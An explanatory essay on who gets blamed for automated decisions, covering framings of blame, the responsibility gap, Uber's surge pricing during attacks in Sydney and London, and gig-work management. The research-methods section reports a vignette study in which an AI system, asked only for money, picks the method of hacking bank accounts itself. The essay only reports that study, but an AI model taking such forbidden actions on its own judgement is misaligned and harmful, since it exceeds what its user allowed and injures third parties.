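# How the public assigns responsibility for automated decisions

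## Four ways of explaining an automated decision

An automated decision is an outcome for a person that software produces with little or no human judgement in the individual case. Examples include ride-hailing fares, the order of posts in a social media feed, some exam grades and many job rejections. When such a decision causes harm, people disagree about who or what is responsible. Philosophers, media scholars and psychologists study this disagreement, partly because someone who blames a computer program will seek redress in a different place from someone who blames an employer.

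Marta, an invented courier, delivers meals by bicycle for an app company. One day in January she opens the app and sees the message "account closed" instead of her orders. Every night a program compares each courier's acceptance rate with a minimum. In December Marta accepted 76 percent of the orders that the app offered her. The minimum was 70 percent until New Year and is now 80. No employee looked at her record. Orders in the city fall after the holidays, and the company has more couriers than it can keep busy. Marta is self-employed, belongs to no union and earns most of her income through the app.

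A fellow courier tells her that the algorithm is hostile to people who turn down long trips. Her brother thinks that managers raised the limit to shed couriers without having to dismiss them. The company's press officer says the account was closed because fewer people order in January, which leaves less work for couriers. A union organiser sees the closure as a threat to everyone who still has an account, since couriers who fear closure will take badly paid orders they would otherwise refuse. Nobody disputes the record, but the brother and the organiser add a motive.

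Each of these explanations is a framing, a way of describing an event that identifies a cause and someone or something to blame. In the independent-agent framing, which the fellow courier uses, people speak of the algorithm as deciding, wanting or erring, and they hold responsible a piece of software that can neither reply nor pay compensation. In the brother's company-tool framing, the algorithm carries out the aims of the organisation that runs it, so people hold that organisation responsible, though it is sometimes a public body rather than a company. In the press officer's market-law framing, the outcome results from supply and demand, which nobody chose, so nobody is held responsible. In the organiser's means-of-control framing, the algorithm disciplines people or entrenches inequalities of class, race, sex or bargaining power, and responsibility falls on those who hold the power, perhaps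 along with the legislators who let them.

These four categories are a convenient way to sort the evidence and don't come from any single study, and people mix the framings freely. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) treat algorithms as a tool when they write that companies use them to hire and fire workers. A few lines later, they describe the app itself as acting when they write that workers can lose their income overnight "when an app switches them off". *Humble tools of divine intervention*, a commentary on social media, deliberately combines two framings, arguing that "The Algorithm" is a tool and that its owners use it to control what other people see and think.

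An explanation can also be partly true. The program closed Marta's account without human help, managers raised the limit, orders fell, and couriers in her position have little bargaining power. The omissions in each explanation matter more than its errors. The press officer is right that orders fell in January, for instance, but leaves out that the company could have offered everyone fewer hours instead of closing accounts.

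### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

The everyday word "responsible" has several meanings, and someone can be responsible in one sense but not another. Causing a harm means helping to bring it about. Blame is a moral judgement that someone acted wrongly. Liability is legal, and a court can order a liable party to pay compensation or accept a penalty. Accountability is an identifiable party's duty to explain a decision, accept a challenge to it and bear the consequences.

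Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), uses an example from Bernard Williams to distinguish causing a harm from being to blame for it, being liable for it and owing an answer for it. A lorry driver who has taken every precaution runs over a child through bad luck. He caused the death, but nobody can fairly blame him. A court could still hold him liable under strict liability, which takes no account of care. Kiener argues that the driver also owes the parents an answer, because he caused a kind of harm that every driver has an obligation to guard against. The answer may be short, but if he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him, he would wrong the family again by disrespecting them. Kiener concedes that most philosophers do not recognise such a duty where there is no fault, and he offers it as the best account of how such cases look to us, not as something he has proved.

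The duty to answer is the one Marta needs most. Suppose her phone kept losing its signal and the program counted offers that never reached her as refusals. A network fault then caused the closure, and perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the company can still owe her an explanation and a second look. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, a 2024 law on app-based work, provides for this kind of answer. It includes rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions, according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026). *UE muda hoje as regras para estafetas e motoristas* (Gonçalves, 2026) reports that platforms may no longer suspend accounts by automated decision alone. Whether a courier can use these rights yet depends on where she works. *Only four EU countries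 met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 for implementing the directive.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that when a machine learns, nobody can be held responsible for what it does. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen otherwise. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user along with the instructions. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode.

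A learning machine upsets this arrangement because it keeps changing its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because it arose from what the lift had learned in that building. Better engineering would not remove the problem either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to learn. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to bear responsibility for what it does, and calls these cases the responsibility gap. A recent version of the worry concerns AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the prospect of an AI that people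 trust to settle disputes and that keeps settling them when its owner is no longer there.

The usual reply is that people chose to build the machine and put it to work. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) grounds this reply in how machine learning works and uses it to interpret recent American rulings, including some on chatbots. Machine learning cannot begin until someone specifies an objective function, the formula that scores the system's performance. People then select the data, decide where and for whom to deploy the system, and monitor it afterwards or fail to.

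Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker of a die with only one face knows what will come up. The maker of a fair die chooses only the range of possible results, and is responsible for the risks in that range according to what he knew or should have known. On this view, deliberate decisions that made a category of output a foreseeable risk are enough for liability, even if no one intended the specific output. The chain of responsibility would break only if a system could replace its objectives with new ones that owed nothing to human input, which Hilbert thinks no existing system can do.

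The gap argument requires a system that learns, so it hardly applies to Marta's company, which closed her account under a fixed limit that somebody typed in. Matthias notes that people can inspect and correct programs built from explicit rules. If the company instead used a learned model to predict which couriers would soon quit, and closed their accounts in advance, nobody would have chosen to close Marta's account, but somebody would still have chosen to let a prediction close accounts with no human check. That choice is open to criticism whether or not anyone foresaw its effect on her.

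*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls the two sides "fatalists", who hold that nothing can close the gap, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can handle the uncertainty. Much of their disagreement seems to be about blame. Matthias has a point, since it is unfair to blame an engineer for behaviour she could not have predicted, but a company can still owe an explanation for a decision it did not predict. Kiener even speaks of an abundance of responsibility, because when a driverless vehicle kills someone, engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users may all bear some responsibility.

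When many people help cause a harm, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), the classic case in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three of their deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all helped cause the accidents, and the analysts who studied them found it hard to blame any one person. Hilbert concedes that AI poses a similar difficulty, because a victim may have to prove what each of several firms contributed and find the fault inside a model that outsiders cannot read.

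### What "the algorithm" refers to

When a person blames "the algorithm," it is unclear exactly what they are blaming. In computer science, the word means a finite series of exact steps for solving a problem. Savolainen (2023) explains in *Who is the algorithm?* that what affects people's lives is a larger working system of code, data and people with goals, who keep adjusting it. Marta's program only compares two numbers, and her phone would display the same two words wherever in the system the fault lay. The fault might lie in the data, if the count of her refusals is wrong, or in the 80 percent target. It might also lie in a business rule that requires closure when a warning would have been enough, or with support staff who reject appeals by standard letter.

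Beer (2017), in *The social power of algorithms*, thinks it is a mistake to treat the algorithm as "a lone detached actor", because designers build it with particular outcomes in mind, often commercial ones. He also distinguishes the code from the notion of the algorithm, which has its own influence because it suggests objective calculation. Organisations can use that impression to deflect blame. Jones (2021), in *The text is reading you*, cites United Airlines, which blamed an algorithm after staff forcibly removed a passenger from a flight in 2017, as an institution shifting the blame for its own bad behaviour. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that a program that appears to give reasons for its decisions looks more like a proper target of blame, and that its designers could use it to avoid blame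 themselves. They also warn that the people subject to a decision may be blamed for it, because an explanation makes them look as if they had been in control.

Scholars differ over where an algorithm's influence comes from. Savolainen builds her dissertation on a contrast between two pictures. In one, algorithms are an outside force that manipulates users for the benefit of corporations. In the other, they reflect what people already do and want, so users who dislike their feed are seeing the results of their own behaviour and preferences. She quotes Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, who told users in 2021 that the reach of their posts varies because "what you are competing with changes", with Mother's Day as his example. His explanation is a clear case of the market-law framing, while the outside-force picture can include the other three framings at once. Savolainen accepts neither picture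 fully, because users do shape the system but have little say over which of their actions become data or what the system is designed to maximise.

Jones offers a different sorting, this time from users. Over two years, university students in Hong Kong and the United Kingdom interviewed friends, kept blogs and drew up inventories of the algorithms in their lives. They agreed on six metaphors:

- an agent with a mind of its own
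- an authority that is smarter than its users
- an adversary to cheat or hack
- a resource for communicating with other people
- an audience that watches and judges
- an oracle with something like magical powers

These six metaphors describe what sort of partner people take an algorithm to be, and they say little about blame. They don't correspond one-to-one to the four framings. One student suspected that artists pay Spotify to play their songs more often in shuffle mode. Jones classifies this under "agent" because the student credited the algorithm with an ulterior motive, but in the terms used for Marta's case it is a company-tool explanation. None of the metaphors matches the market-law framing.

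Jones also records a group of British students arguing over whether an algorithm can be racist. One suggested that the designers might be to blame, another doubted that they had done it on purpose, and a third said that only the result mattered. Jones focuses less on whom the students really held responsible than on how people use such statements to present themselves as more or less responsible. For example, someone who blames an algorithm for an impulse purchase is also making an excuse. What people say about blame is therefore imperfect evidence of what they believe, which affects how reliable each method of studying blame is.

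### How researchers study blame

One method is to collect posts from social media and sort them by the explanation they contain. Posts are good evidence of which explanations are in circulation and in what words, and no researcher prompted them. They do not represent the public, however. Many people have no account on a given platform, most of those who do will never post about an algorithm, and people often write because they are annoyed. The search can also bias the result. For *The algorithmic imaginary*, Bucher (2016) searched Twitter over nine months for phrases such as "Facebook algorithm" and for "algorithm" together with "creepy" or "great", and picked out by hand the tweets that seemed personal. That suited her aim of learning how encounters with algorithms feel. It would be a misleading measure of blame, since it would miss anyone who complained about Facebook without using the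 word "algorithm", and so make the independent-agent framing look more common than it is.

Researchers use interviews to learn people's reasons. They draw out folk theories, which are ordinary users' informal explanations of how a system works and why, and ask what people do differently as a result. Bucher wrote to 47 of the people whose tweets she had found, and 25 agreed to answer three or four questions by email. A group like this can reveal ways of thinking that a survey designer would not have thought to ask about, but it cannot show how common they are.

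Even simple counts depend on the question asked. Bucher cites two studies from 2015 that seem to conflict. Eslami and colleagues found that 62.5 percent of 40 Facebook users did not know that software selected the posts in their feeds. Rader and Gray found that 75 percent of 464 respondents did not think they saw everything their friends posted. Both figures may be right, because a person can notice that posts are missing without suspecting software.

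Researchers use vignette experiments to find out what changes people's judgements. Randomly assigned groups judge versions of a short story that differ in one detail. The detail might relate to mind perception, which is how much people credit a thing with the capacity to plan and act, or to feel. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how much the AI decided for itself. About 160 British and American participants, recruited through the paid research site Prolific, read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In one version the user orders the hacking, and in another the user only asks for money and the AI picks the method. Participants scored cause and blame separately from 0 to 100.

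| | User's cause | User's blame | AI's cause | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 82 | 87 | 62 | 47 |
| AI picks the method | 51 | 50 | 80 | 74 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the AI well above the middle of the scale as a cause but slightly below it for blame, so they seem to distinguish causation from blame. When nobody had ordered it, they still assigned plenty of blame, most of it to the AI. The responsibility gap that philosophers describe apparently has little effect on ordinary judgement, although this doesn't show whether anyone deserved the blame.

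Because participants are assigned to groups at random and only one detail changes, a difference between the groups' judgments is good evidence that the detail caused it. But the stories are artificial. Participants can rate only the parties the researchers include, and that choice matters a good deal. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, participants rated the developer as highly causal and lowered their ratings of the user, but not of the AI. The stories also state who did what, which a courier whose account has been closed seldom knows.

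## Uber's surge pricing in emergencies

Uber's software raises fares for everyone in an area when there are more ride requests than available drivers. This surge pricing caused scandals in Sydney in December 2014 and London in June 2017, because fares rose while people were trying to escape armed attacks. Riders saw only a higher fare on a screen, and people disagreed about who or what had raised it.

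### Sydney, December 2014

On 15 December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in Sydney's central business district. Police sealed off the surrounding blocks, and many people opened the Uber app to get out. Fares rose to four times the usual rate, with a minimum of A$100. Uber quoted one customer $145 to $184 for a trip to the airport, according to the Australian news site Crikey.

At 1.35pm, more than three hours into the siege, Uber's Sydney office tweeted that it was concerned about events and that fares had gone up "to encourage more drivers to come online". Newstalk (2014) reprinted the tweet and a reply asking whether fares had really "increased out of concern". CNN Money (2014) quoted another user, who wrote, "Raising prices during a terrorist siege?? Shameful."

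Uber reversed its position 50 minutes after the tweet. It offered free rides out of the centre and promised refunds, at first of up to A$200, though it later said it had repaid all the higher fares in full. The Register (2014) reported that Uber kept paying drivers premium rates while passengers travelled free.

Uber apologised eight days later. In *An Apology*, Curran (2014) wrote for the company that surge pricing "is algorithmic and kicks in automatically", then admitted: "We didn't stop surge pricing immediately. This was the wrong decision." The statement therefore attributes the rise in fares to software and its continuation to people. Mumbrella's *Uber apologises over Sydney Siege price surge* points out that the apology did not address the company's own tweets about the higher fares. The tweets matter for blame because they show that by 1.35pm staff knew about the siege and were defending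 the higher fares.

### London, June 2017

Just after 10pm on Saturday 3 June 2017, three men drove a van into pedestrians on London Bridge and then stabbed people in the streets nearby. The fact-checking site Snopes found that the Metropolitan Police first tweeted about the attack at 10.28pm and the ambulance service at 10.37pm. Uber says it suspended surge pricing near the attack at 10.50pm and across central London at about 11.40pm.

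Riders posted screenshots of their fares. *Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Attack* (John, 2017) reported that one rider called a fare at 2.1 times the normal rate "lower than low" and another user called for a boycott. A self-described fan of the company complained that a £7 trip from Knightsbridge to Victoria now cost £40 (International Business Times, 2017). Others compared Uber with London's black cab drivers, some of whom were taking people home for free. The Independent's *Uber slammed for being slow to turn off ‘surge pricing’ after rampage* mentions both the hashtag #deleteuber and the black cab trade's already bitter dispute with Uber, so some of the anger may have come from competitors.

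Uber's London manager said that the company had acted as soon as it heard about the attack and that rides from around the affected area would be free (Elvidge, 2017, *London Bridge Attack*). Uber made the refunds the next day, and the tone on Twitter softened. Some users disputed the timing. International Business Times UK's *'Lower than low': Uber slammed for surge pricing during London Bridge attacks* reports claims that Uber took about two hours to suspend surge pricing, and ITPro's *Uber refunds journeys during London Bridge terror attack* mentions someone who said that surge fares continued past midnight. Geography could explain part of this disagreement, because a rider in Knightsbridge, several kilometres west of London Bridge, could have paid a surge fare at 11.30pm without contradicting Uber's account. A surge fare in central London after midnight would contradict it.

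### How people explained the fares

Nobody seems to have counted the reactions to either event, and journalists quoted the angriest. The company-tool framing is by far the most common in the posts they chose. Users said Uber was profiting, and they addressed their complaints to its account. Crikey rejected the excuse "I was just following algorithms" and added that "the business is responsible for how its computer algorithms work."

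The framing of the algorithm as an independent agent came mostly from Uber and people sympathetic to it. SiliconANGLE's *Uber apologizes for surge pricing during Sydney terror attack* (2014) called the criticism unfair because the company's "algorithms automatically increased the cost". Snopes wrote that nobody at Uber had decided to raise prices in London, but said in the next sentence that staff can switch surge pricing off by hand. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Uber jacked up prices during Sydney hostage crisis* also attributed the increase to the algorithm, but wrote that it had responded "as designed", which points back to the people who designed it.

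Uber's tweet about encouraging drivers uses the market-law framing, as does a Crikey reader's comment that the fares were a reaction to supply and demand in a free market. The means-of-control framing is rare in this material. In the clearest example, a reader responding to a defence of surge pricing objected that the practice discriminates against poorer people in the same danger. One London user blamed the drivers, asking why they were charging up to ten times the fare instead of helping. That complaint fits none of the four framings, and it was mistaken because Uber's drivers do not set the price.

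### What the software does and what the company chooses

This invented example shows how a surge fare arises. In an ordinary 15 minutes, a city centre has 100 free drivers and about 100 people who want a ride, and the average trip costs $20. Then an alarm empties the offices, and 300 people want a ride at that price. The app multiplies the standard fare by a number called the surge multiplier. Suppose each increase of 0.25 in the multiplier leads 30 people to give up and brings in 10 more drivers.

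| Multiplier | Fare | Requests | Drivers | Requests without a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $20 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.5 | $30 | 240 | 120 | 120 |
| 2.0 | $40 | 180 | 140 | 40 |
| 2.25 | $45 | 150 | 150 | 0 |

At a multiplier of 2.25, everyone who still asks for a car gets one, and 50 more people travel than at the standard fare. The other 150 have dropped out, some because they could easily walk and some because they did not have $45. If the company keeps 20 percent of each fare, its revenue for the 15 minutes rises from $400 to $1,350.

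People at the company decide much of this in advance. They draw the zone, and including a neighbouring district with 100 idle drivers would have halved the shortage at the standard fare. They also set the cap. With a cap of 1.5, the fare stops at $30, and half of the 240 people who still want a ride go without.

Uber also chooses how quickly surge prices change. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, found that the multiplier stayed at some levels for only five minutes after a New York concert. A slower system would give staff time to find out why requests had jumped. The company also decides how to divide the extra money with drivers. *Driver Surge Pricing* (2019) compares multiplying a driver's pay with adding a fixed sum to it. The fixed sum is the same for short and long trips, while a multiplier favours long ones.

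Finally, staff can override the software. Suppose they charge riders $20 but pay drivers the $36 that a driver would keep from a $45 fare. The same 150 drivers come, and the company pays $2,400 to make up the difference. This is close to what Uber did in Sydney after it changed its mind, except that riders there paid nothing. The high pay still attracts drivers, as a surge fare would, but the low fare no longer reduces requests. Because 300 people still want 150 cars, the company needs some other way to choose among them.

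### The economic defence

The best-known arguments for leaving the fare alone appear in *The public are wrong. A defence of ‘heartless’ surge-pricing*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. The article concerns a bombing in the Chelsea district of New York in September 2016, when Uber fares nearly doubled, according to Fortune (2016). It argues that high fares in an emergency lead people to put off trips such as shopping, which leaves cars for those in danger, and encourage drivers to start work or come over from quieter districts. It also argues that a cap hides the shortage and makes it worse.

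Fares below a certain level also reduce the number of people who get a ride at all, which is bad for rich and poor riders alike. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, explain that when a ride-hailing app runs out of idle cars nearby, it starts sending drivers to distant customers. These drivers spend their time on the way to pickups, so they complete fewer trips and earn less, and even fewer cars are available for the next customer.

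Hall and his co-authors compare two nights in New York. In March 2015, after a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden, up to four times the normal number of people opened the app nearby. The surge multiplier rose to as much as 1.8, the number of drivers in the area doubled, and riders waited 2.6 minutes on average. The share of requests that ended in a completed trip did not fall. On New Year's Eve a few months before, a technical fault turned off surge pricing across the city for 26 minutes, when fares had been 2.7 times the standard rate. Waits lengthened and the share of completed requests dropped sharply.

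The New Year's fault makes this better evidence than most, because it occurred at random while demand was high. But two of the three authors worked for Uber, and the third used Uber's data, though the company did not pay him. The size of the effect is also unclear. According to the full paper, most riders did not get a ride during the fault, but the abstract by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko on Uber's website reports that 25 percent of requests went unfulfilled and that the wait was 8 minutes. The authors concede that drivers may have gone to the concert because they knew when it would end, and the New Year's fault also erased the data on drivers. The study therefore provides stronger support for the claim that high fares ration cars than for the claim that they attract drivers.

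That weakness matters in an emergency, because drivers can't plan for a siege as they can for a concert, and some will stay away from a gunman at any price. The think tank's rationing argument, that people in danger will care less about the fare and so be more likely to get a car, is true only of people who can pay. When a reader raised this objection under the article, another asked whether those people would be better off with no ride at all. That depends on who would get the cars at a lower fare. They would tend to go to whoever opened the app first, who would not necessarily be in greater need.

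The case for surge pricing is stronger on ordinary days, though the gains are modest. In *Who Benefits From Surge Pricing?*, Castillo (2025) built a model from Uber data and estimated that surge pricing raises total welfare by 2.15 percent of gross revenue, compared with a uniform price level that Uber sets. The effects differed substantially between riders and drivers. Since emergencies are rare, a company could cap fares during them and keep nearly all of this benefit.

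### Why the override matters

All of this economics could be right and Uber could still have chosen the fare. Uber sets fares centrally, whereas in a market for used bicycles thousands of sellers each set a price, and no single person can freeze them all. Uber's staff chose to end surge pricing in Sydney and London. Demand rose in both cities, but it raised fares through a rule that Uber had written and could suspend. The think tank itself says that Uber suspended surge pricing in New York probably because it feared for its reputation, which is a business decision. Defenders of surge pricing can argue that leaving it on would have been right, but they have to defend that as Uber's decision.

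Although Uber can override surge pricing, how much blame it deserves depends on what its staff knew and how quickly they acted. In Sydney, staff knew about the siege and kept fares up. In London, they acted 22 minutes after the first police tweet, so critics can fairly accuse them of slow monitoring at most. Uber still refunded riders in both cities. The London refund looks like the kind of answer that Kiener thinks his careful lorry driver owes for causing harm, though Uber may not have been at fault.

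### Snow shovels and fairness

People condemned this kind of price rise long before software set fares. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reports telephone interviews with residents of Toronto and Vancouver in 1984 and 1985. One question described a hardware shop that had been selling snow shovels for $15 and raised the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of 107 respondents, 82 percent called this unfair. The paper contrasts the public's view with that of economists, for whom such a rise is "as natural as water finding its level".

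Respondents accepted some price increases. When a grocer paid 30 cents more for each lettuce and passed the cost on, 79 percent found it acceptable. Kahneman and his colleagues explain that customers feel entitled to the usual price and allow a firm its usual profit, so a firm may raise prices to protect that profit but not to exploit a shortage. Respondents were harsher still about a landlord who raised the rent after learning that the tenant had taken a job nearby, which 91 percent called unfair. That case is less like surge pricing, which applies to everyone in an area, than like what Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found in 2026, when riders were quoted different prices for the same trip.

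These rules help explain why Uber's tweet failed. It presented the higher fare as the cost of getting drivers onto the road, and people usually accept price increases that cover higher costs. But Uber takes a percentage of each fare, so it also earns more per trip when fares rise. Another survey question suggests that this extra income matters. Asked about a shop that auctioned its last popular doll before Christmas, 74 percent of respondents disapproved, but only 21 percent did when the proceeds went to UNICEF.

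In the survey question, a shop raises the price, and no version included a machine that changed the price by itself, so respondents had nobody else to blame. The survey therefore shows that the outrage doesn't require an algorithm, but not whether an algorithm would have reduced the blame on the shop.

People's sense of the usual price can also change. In experiments, Herz and Taubinsky, in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, found that buyers used to high prices were more likely to think them fair. Regular Uber customers might therefore come to accept surge fares on a Saturday night, though they would not necessarily accept them during a terrorist attack.

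### Emergency caps

Uber already had a policy for emergencies in the United States when the Sydney siege began. It had been accused of price gouging during Hurricane Sandy, and in July 2014 it agreed with New York's attorney general to limit emergency fares (Snyder, 2014, *Emergency in New York?*). New York law forbids "unconscionably excessive prices" during "abnormal disruptions of the market", as quoted by VentureBeat. The law dates from the late 1970s, when heating oil was becoming expensive, and the agreement applied it to Uber for three years, according to Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*.

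The cap limited fares to the range of prices charged in the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest, according to the Associated Press' *NY reaches price limit deal with car service Uber* (2014). Uber extended a similar rule to other American cities. It also promised, in *Partnership with American Red Cross to Support Cities and Citizens During Disasters*, to donate its 20 percent commission on surge trips during disasters. That removes Uber's gain from the higher fare, much as the UNICEF donation removed the company's gain in the doll auction.

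A cap of this kind still permits high fares. Before a snowstorm in January 2015, Uber's cap was 2.8 times the normal price in New York and 2.9 times in Boston, according to Fortune (2015). Both are higher than the 2.1 times that angered a London rider two years later. Lyft, Uber's main American rival, capped its fares at double the normal price.

After Sydney, Uber said it was working on a global policy. By September 2018 it had a security centre that watched for emergencies around the clock and could cap fares and refund earlier charges, according to Engadget's *Uber pledges to cap trip pricing during major emergencies* (2018). When a gunman attacked passengers on the Brooklyn subway in April 2022, Uber turned off surge pricing in the area, capped prices across the city and promised refunds, according to *Uber and Lyft halt surge pricing after New York City shooting* (Davalos, 2022).

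Such a system works only if someone notices the emergency. On 8 March 2023 Sydney's whole train network stopped, and one stranded passenger tweeted that a $20 fare had become $216. The New Daily (2023) understood that surge pricing had started automatically and ran for about an hour from 2.45pm. Uber offered refunds and said the state transport authority had not told it about the failure. According to SBS's *'One line of code' could have fixed Uber's surge pricing*, Uber also said its software has a built-in limit and questioned some of the reported fares.

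The state government then negotiated an agreement with Uber, which Startup Daily's *NSW strikes deal with Uber to limit surge pricing* (2023) reported on 1 June. The agreement gives Uber's security staff a direct contact in the state's transport control centre and limits surge fares during unplanned disruptions to public transport. The limit is double the normal fare, according to The Daily Aus' *Uber will limit surge pricing in NSW*. In the NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement*, the transport minister defended keeping some surge pricing as an incentive for drivers. In effect, she accepted part of the economic argument but capped the fares. Sydney commuters paid up to double during a rail dispute and severe storms in January 2025, which was within the 2023 limit, but Packer's report was still headlined *‘Not fair’: Uber fare prices double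 as trains cancelled amid rail dispute*.

Uber now has four regional security centres, which "may immediately cap trip pricing" when they think a major emergency has occurred. Its published policy, which was online in January 2026, gives no maximum multiplier and no deadline for acting, though the company says it follows local emergency laws. Uber also says it will review cases where "unintended charges" may have occurred and work to refund them. Riders can report a problem through the app, but where no law or agreement applies, Uber decides what counts as an emergency and how high the fare may go.

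## Ride-hailing drivers and couriers

Uber's passengers, including those angered by surge fares in Sydney and London, deal with its software only during a trip. Similar software governs drivers' and couriers' whole working day. It offers them jobs, sets their pay and deadlines, and can cut off their income. The means-of-control framing was rare among the passengers but is common in research on these workers.

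### From the job offer to the closed account

*Rideshare Transparency* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Uber's software chooses which driver to offer a ride, based partly on distance and traffic. The software also avoids pairing drivers and riders who have had a bad encounter before. In some regions the app shows drivers the pay and route in advance, while in others they learn what they earned only after the ride.

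Promotions change drivers' pay from hour to hour. Besides surge pricing, Uber offers "quests", which pay a bonus for a set number of rides, such as $25 for ten. One driver complained that a $200 bonus for 40 rides only guaranteed earnings of $200, so drivers who had already earned that much from those rides got nothing extra. Couriers also have a deadline for each order. According to a magazine investigation translated into English by Chuang (2020), a collective that writes about China's economy, the software at Meituan, China's largest food-delivery company, even estimates how long riders will spend in lifts.

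Customers then rate the worker. A low average rating, too many cancelled jobs or a pattern that looks like fraud can lead to suspension or to "deactivation", the usual word for closing an account. Workers can see their own ratings and acceptance rates, but they don't know how much these figures affect the next offer.

Nagaraj Rao and colleagues used a language model to search more than a million Reddit posts and comments from forums for Uber and Lyft drivers. They counted 31,340 complaints about missing or misleading information, and about a fifth concerned how bonuses work and who qualifies for them. The counts are rough, because when the researchers checked a sample, they agreed with only 55 percent of the concerns the model picked out at the first stage, though later stages removed some of the errors.

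### How Uber steered drivers without giving orders

*Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) examines how Uber managed drivers it called independent. Between December 2014 and September 2015, Rosenblat and Stark collected about 1,350 items from five online forums, including posts and emails from Uber's support staff, and interviewed seven drivers at length. They also read the company's contracts, advertisements and court filings.

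They found that Uber seldom gave drivers direct orders and instead steered them through what the app showed and hid. A driver had about 15 seconds to accept a request, without knowing the destination or the fare. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5. After a $1 fee and a 20 percent commission, the driver kept $3.20 before paying for petrol. A driver in North Carolina said he might drive for 15 minutes to carry someone half a mile. Drivers could refuse requests, but Uber expected them to accept 80 or 90 percent and could close the accounts of those who cancelled unprofitable trips.

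A driver who tried to stop work might see the message "Are you sure you want to go offline? Demand is very high". Rosenblat and Stark point out that an ordinary employer would have to ask for the extra hours, while this message presents demand as the reason to stay. Some messages about demand were only forecasts. When one driver complained that the promised "biggest night of the year" was very quiet, support staff replied that predictions would never be completely accurate.

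Ratings worked similarly. Drivers needed an average of about 4.6 out of 5 to keep their accounts, and Uber emailed them descriptions of what highly rated drivers did. In court, the company said these were suggestions. That was formally true, but drivers who could lose their accounts had good reason to treat the advice as rules.

Rosenblat and Stark call all this "soft control", which is close to the means-of-control framing. They also argue that talk of algorithms and neutral matching helped Uber by making its role look smaller. Uber's contract called it "a technology services provider", and its founder, Travis Kalanick, said of fares, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price," adding that Uber had algorithms to determine what the market was. This is the market-law framing, with the algorithm used to measure the market. Such language was also useful in legal disputes.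 When blind and disabled passengers sued for discrimination, Uber argued that the Americans with Disabilities Act did not apply to it as it did to taxi companies.

People who post on driver forums may be angrier than most, but the evidence of control is still strong because much of it consists of Uber's own rules and messages. The argument about language is harder to support. Rosenblat and Stark show that Uber talked this way and stood to gain if regulators believed it, but they did not study whether anyone did. Many drivers clearly didn't, since they called the charts Uber used to defend fare cuts "Uber math", and none of the seven interviewees thought that driving for Uber made them entrepreneurs. In *Fissures in Algorithmic Power*, Ferrari and Graham (2021) make the related accusation that platforms blame software glitches for misconduct such as wage theft. If so, the company itself is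 using the independent-agent framing.

### Drivers who play the system

Workers also push back. *The Uber Game* analyses 9,355 threads from a large international forum for Uber drivers, combining closer reading with software that groups the threads by vocabulary and finds their most distinctive terms. Like Rosenblat and Stark's work, it concludes that hidden rules put drivers at a disadvantage. But it also describes drivers working out the rules together and exploiting them, much as players do with a video game. Ferrari and Graham warn that workers who trick a platform risk losing their accounts.

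*The Work of Taxi Drivers Under Algorithmic Control* (Shevchuk, Chizhova and Demina, 2021) gives a more favourable picture of the platforms. It draws on interviews with 26 Moscow drivers who found passengers through apps, and it distinguishes directive from manipulative control. The apps distribute orders, set prices, monitor drivers and deactivate some of them, but on the whole they rely more on incentives and penalties than on dictating every move. The drivers disliked the opaque rules, constant rating and lack of human contact, but they valued the easy entry, flexible hours and absence of a formal hierarchy.

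Some of this difference may come from the method. Few drivers will start a forum thread to say they like choosing their own hours, but an interviewer can ask about it. A driver can also enjoy her hours and still resent how the app treats her. Neither study counted how many drivers blame each party.

### The case for the platforms

Platforms say they match independent workers with customers, and flexibility is the best evidence for this claim. In a 2015 survey that Uber commissioned, 85 percent of drivers agreed that flexibility was a major reason for driving. Some rules that look like control also protect passengers. If drivers saw the destination before accepting a ride, they could refuse people going to poor neighbourhoods. One Seattle driver told Rosenblat and Stark that she was glad Uber logged every route, because taxi drivers had always been able to cheat passengers with detours.

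Uber also argues that lower fares can help drivers by attracting more passengers. When it cut fares, it showed drivers graphs in which hourly earnings had risen by 25 percent. The drivers on the forums replied that they were working longer hours for the same money.

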